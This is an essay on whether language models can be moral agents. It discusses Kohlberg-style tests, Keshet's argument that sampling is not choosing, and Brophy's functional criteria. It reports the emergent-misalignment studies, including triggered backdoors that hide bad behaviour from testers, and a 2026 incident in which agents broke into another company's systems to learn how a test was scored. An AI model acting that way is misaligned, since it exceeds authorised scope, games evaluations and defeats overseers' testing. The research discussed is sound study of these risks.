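In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow task could change its behavior broadly, an effect they named emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the reply contains a security flaw without mentioning it. The examples dealt only with code and included no discussion of ethics.

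The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile to humans, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions that they had chosen in advance, about 6% were. The trained model still refused most requests for help with something harmful, so the training hadn't simply switched off its safeguards.

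Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a class on computer security. The flaws by themselves therefore can't have caused the change. The difference was whether the reply betrayed the person who had asked for help. This fits Churchland's suggestion that similar vices lie close together, since training on one kind of betrayal seems to have moved the model towards other kinds of wrongdoing.

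Later in 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI examined the internal activity of models that had changed in this way. They found a feature, or recurring pattern of activity, that was strongest when the original model processed quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in a normal model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. Training on a few hundred examples of good conduct undid most of the damage.

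These results seem compatible with Churchland's view that moral skills develop slowly and character takes decades to build, but this is an inference, because none of these researchers was testing his view. Although very little training made a model's conduct worse and then restored it, GPT-4o had already learned from an enormous amount of text how villains and helpful people talk. The new training seems to have changed which of these it imitated, without teaching it either.

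The claim that character consists of those skills is harder for him to keep. If the same skills can serve an honest adviser one week and a treacherous one the next, character must also depend on what directs those skills. The example of the confidence trickster raised the same problem. This evidence also makes sudden conversions seem less absurd, since someone who already understands both ways of living might need only a small change to switch.

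The comparison with people has limits, because nobody has shown that brains learn the way these models do. Also, 6,000 examples is not a small number by human standards. A programmer would need years to secretly sabotage 6,000 customers' programs, and might well become a worse person in other ways by doing it.

### Judgment and conduct

A language model's moral statements can be better than its choices. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral development into six stages, from avoiding punishment to following universal principles, and found that few adults reach the highest ones. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) applies his scale to 13 models and finds that their answers overwhelmingly use the language of the top two stages, regardless of model size or dilemma. Some of the models chose actions that didn't match their justifications. The study suggests testing models on dilemmas where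 the answer that sounds most principled supports the wrong action. A model that has learned only to sound principled should do badly on these.

Developers increasingly use language models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, agents from more than one laboratory acted outside their authorised scope. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test of hacking skill. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

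These incidents show that training a model to give good moral answers doesn't ensure that it will respect limits while pursuing a goal. The agents may still have had moral knowledge. EVR also reasoned well in a testing room and badly in his own life, though his errors were caused by brain damage and mostly harmed himself. The agents need not have been malicious either, because a system trained by reward to raise its score may treat a prohibition as one more obstacle. To compare judgment with conduct properly, researchers would have to ask the same model to judge a written description of such a break-in and also give it the opportunity to commit one.

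### Whether a language model makes choices

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that better conduct would still not make a language model responsible:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. This kind of agency is the free will that matters for responsibility.
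4. Language models have no such thoughts and can't regard their outputs as their own.
5. So language models aren't morally responsible.

Keshet compares a language model with a thermometer. When someone sees a dog in the yard and thinks "there is a dog", the thought is about the dog for the person thinking it. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog is mistaken.

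His title refers to how a model produces text. At each step it gives every possible next token, a word or part of a word, a score $z_i$, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. The temperature $T$ sets how much chance matters. If a model is helping a doctor reply to a patient, for example, the next token might begin either a truthful answer, with a score of 2, or an evasion, with a score of 1. The probability of the truthful answer is about 0.73 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.88 at 0.5. Keshet says that this randomness may look like choosing between alternatives but adds no authorship.

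He is right about that, for the same reason that Greene and Cohen's diner isn't free if random subatomic events pick the soup. But a model can also run without randomness and always take the token with the highest score, so the argument depends on where the scores come from. Suppose someone adds that the patient will refuse treatment unless he hears the truth, and the score for the truth rises to 4, raising its probability to about 0.95. A compatibilist would want to know whether the scores respond to reasons consistently.

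Keshet replies that his view is consistent with compatibilism, but that language models fail its conditions because statistical correlations govern their behaviour and they don't recognise reasons as reasons. But the statistical origin of a network's weights doesn't show that it can't respond to reasons, just as the chemistry of nerve cells doesn't show that people can't. Under Fischer and Ravizza's test, which is based on the pattern of responses, the studies of irrelevant context and question format are better evidence against the models than their training method is. That evidence could change as models improve.

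Fischer and Ravizza also require an agent to take responsibility for the mechanism that produces its acts, and Keshet's case is stronger on this requirement. His example is a model that asserts in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, justifies breaking them in another, and can't reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they can remember what they said and feel bound by it. A model that keeps no record of the first conversation can't reconcile it with the second. Engineers can add a memory, but a model could store a promise without treating it as binding.

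Keshet replies to functionalists that two systems with the same inputs and outputs may differ in whether their states mean anything to them. Most functionalists would agree, because they define mental states by their causal roles inside a system as well as by its visible behaviour. To answer them, Keshet would have to show that the states inside a language model lack the right roles. He appeals instead to Searle and to the fact that models learn mostly from text. He also says that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of learning to predict text, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples answers and its weights change according to how well they score. Its outputs therefore affect what it does later, which is a small step towards the roles a functionalist would look for, though still far from commitment.

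### Functional criteria for artificial moral agents

Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, assumes that language models have no moral agency, understanding or intentions, and asks how well they need to simulate a moral agent before people can safely use them. His example is a driverless public bus controlled by a language model. He thinks older standards don't suit such a system because they require it to be transparent, predictable and able to explain its real reasons.

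Brophy proposes ten criteria instead. The system's behaviour should fit widely accepted moral norms, suit the context, reflect coherent values and acknowledge reasonable disagreement. It should withstand attempts to manipulate it, deserve trust, accept correction and give people some useful insight into its decisions. It should also work without constant supervision and handle new situations imaginatively, even criticising unjust norms in its training data. He admits that many of these are hard to measure.

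The insight need not accurately describe what caused the decision. Suppose the bus stops when a passenger collapses, and it displays a message that his health matters more than the timetable. Brophy would accept the message as "sound confabulation" if it is a good justification, even if something quite different in the network made the bus stop.

He expects critics to call this moral fakery. He replies that people often invent their reasons afterwards too, that safe and fair behaviour matters most for deployment, and that insisting on real agency would rule out systems companies already use. He would accept an actor with no virtues if it reliably behaved as a virtuous person would.

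In the road-map, Haas and colleagues disagree with Brophy over the word "reliably". They think that evidence of acting for the right reasons is probably the best evidence that good behaviour will continue in new situations. If the bus stopped only because other passengers were shouting, it might drive on when someone collapsed quietly. Its message about health would then be a good justification for stopping, but it wouldn't help us predict what the bus will do next.

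Tests can also mislead when a model behaves badly only under certain conditions. Betley and colleagues also trained models to write flawed code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. These models behaved badly on other subjects when the trigger was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have asked thousands of ordinary questions without finding anything wrong. Deliberately attacking a system, as Brophy's criterion of resilience requires, would help, but testers can't try every possible input.

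Brophy and Keshet agree that people remain responsible for what these systems do. Brophy thinks blame probably belongs collectively to designers, companies and regulators, and doesn't try to divide it among them. A passenger who broke her hip when the bus braked would still need to find out whether to sue the manufacturer or the city, even if the system scored high on all ten criteria.
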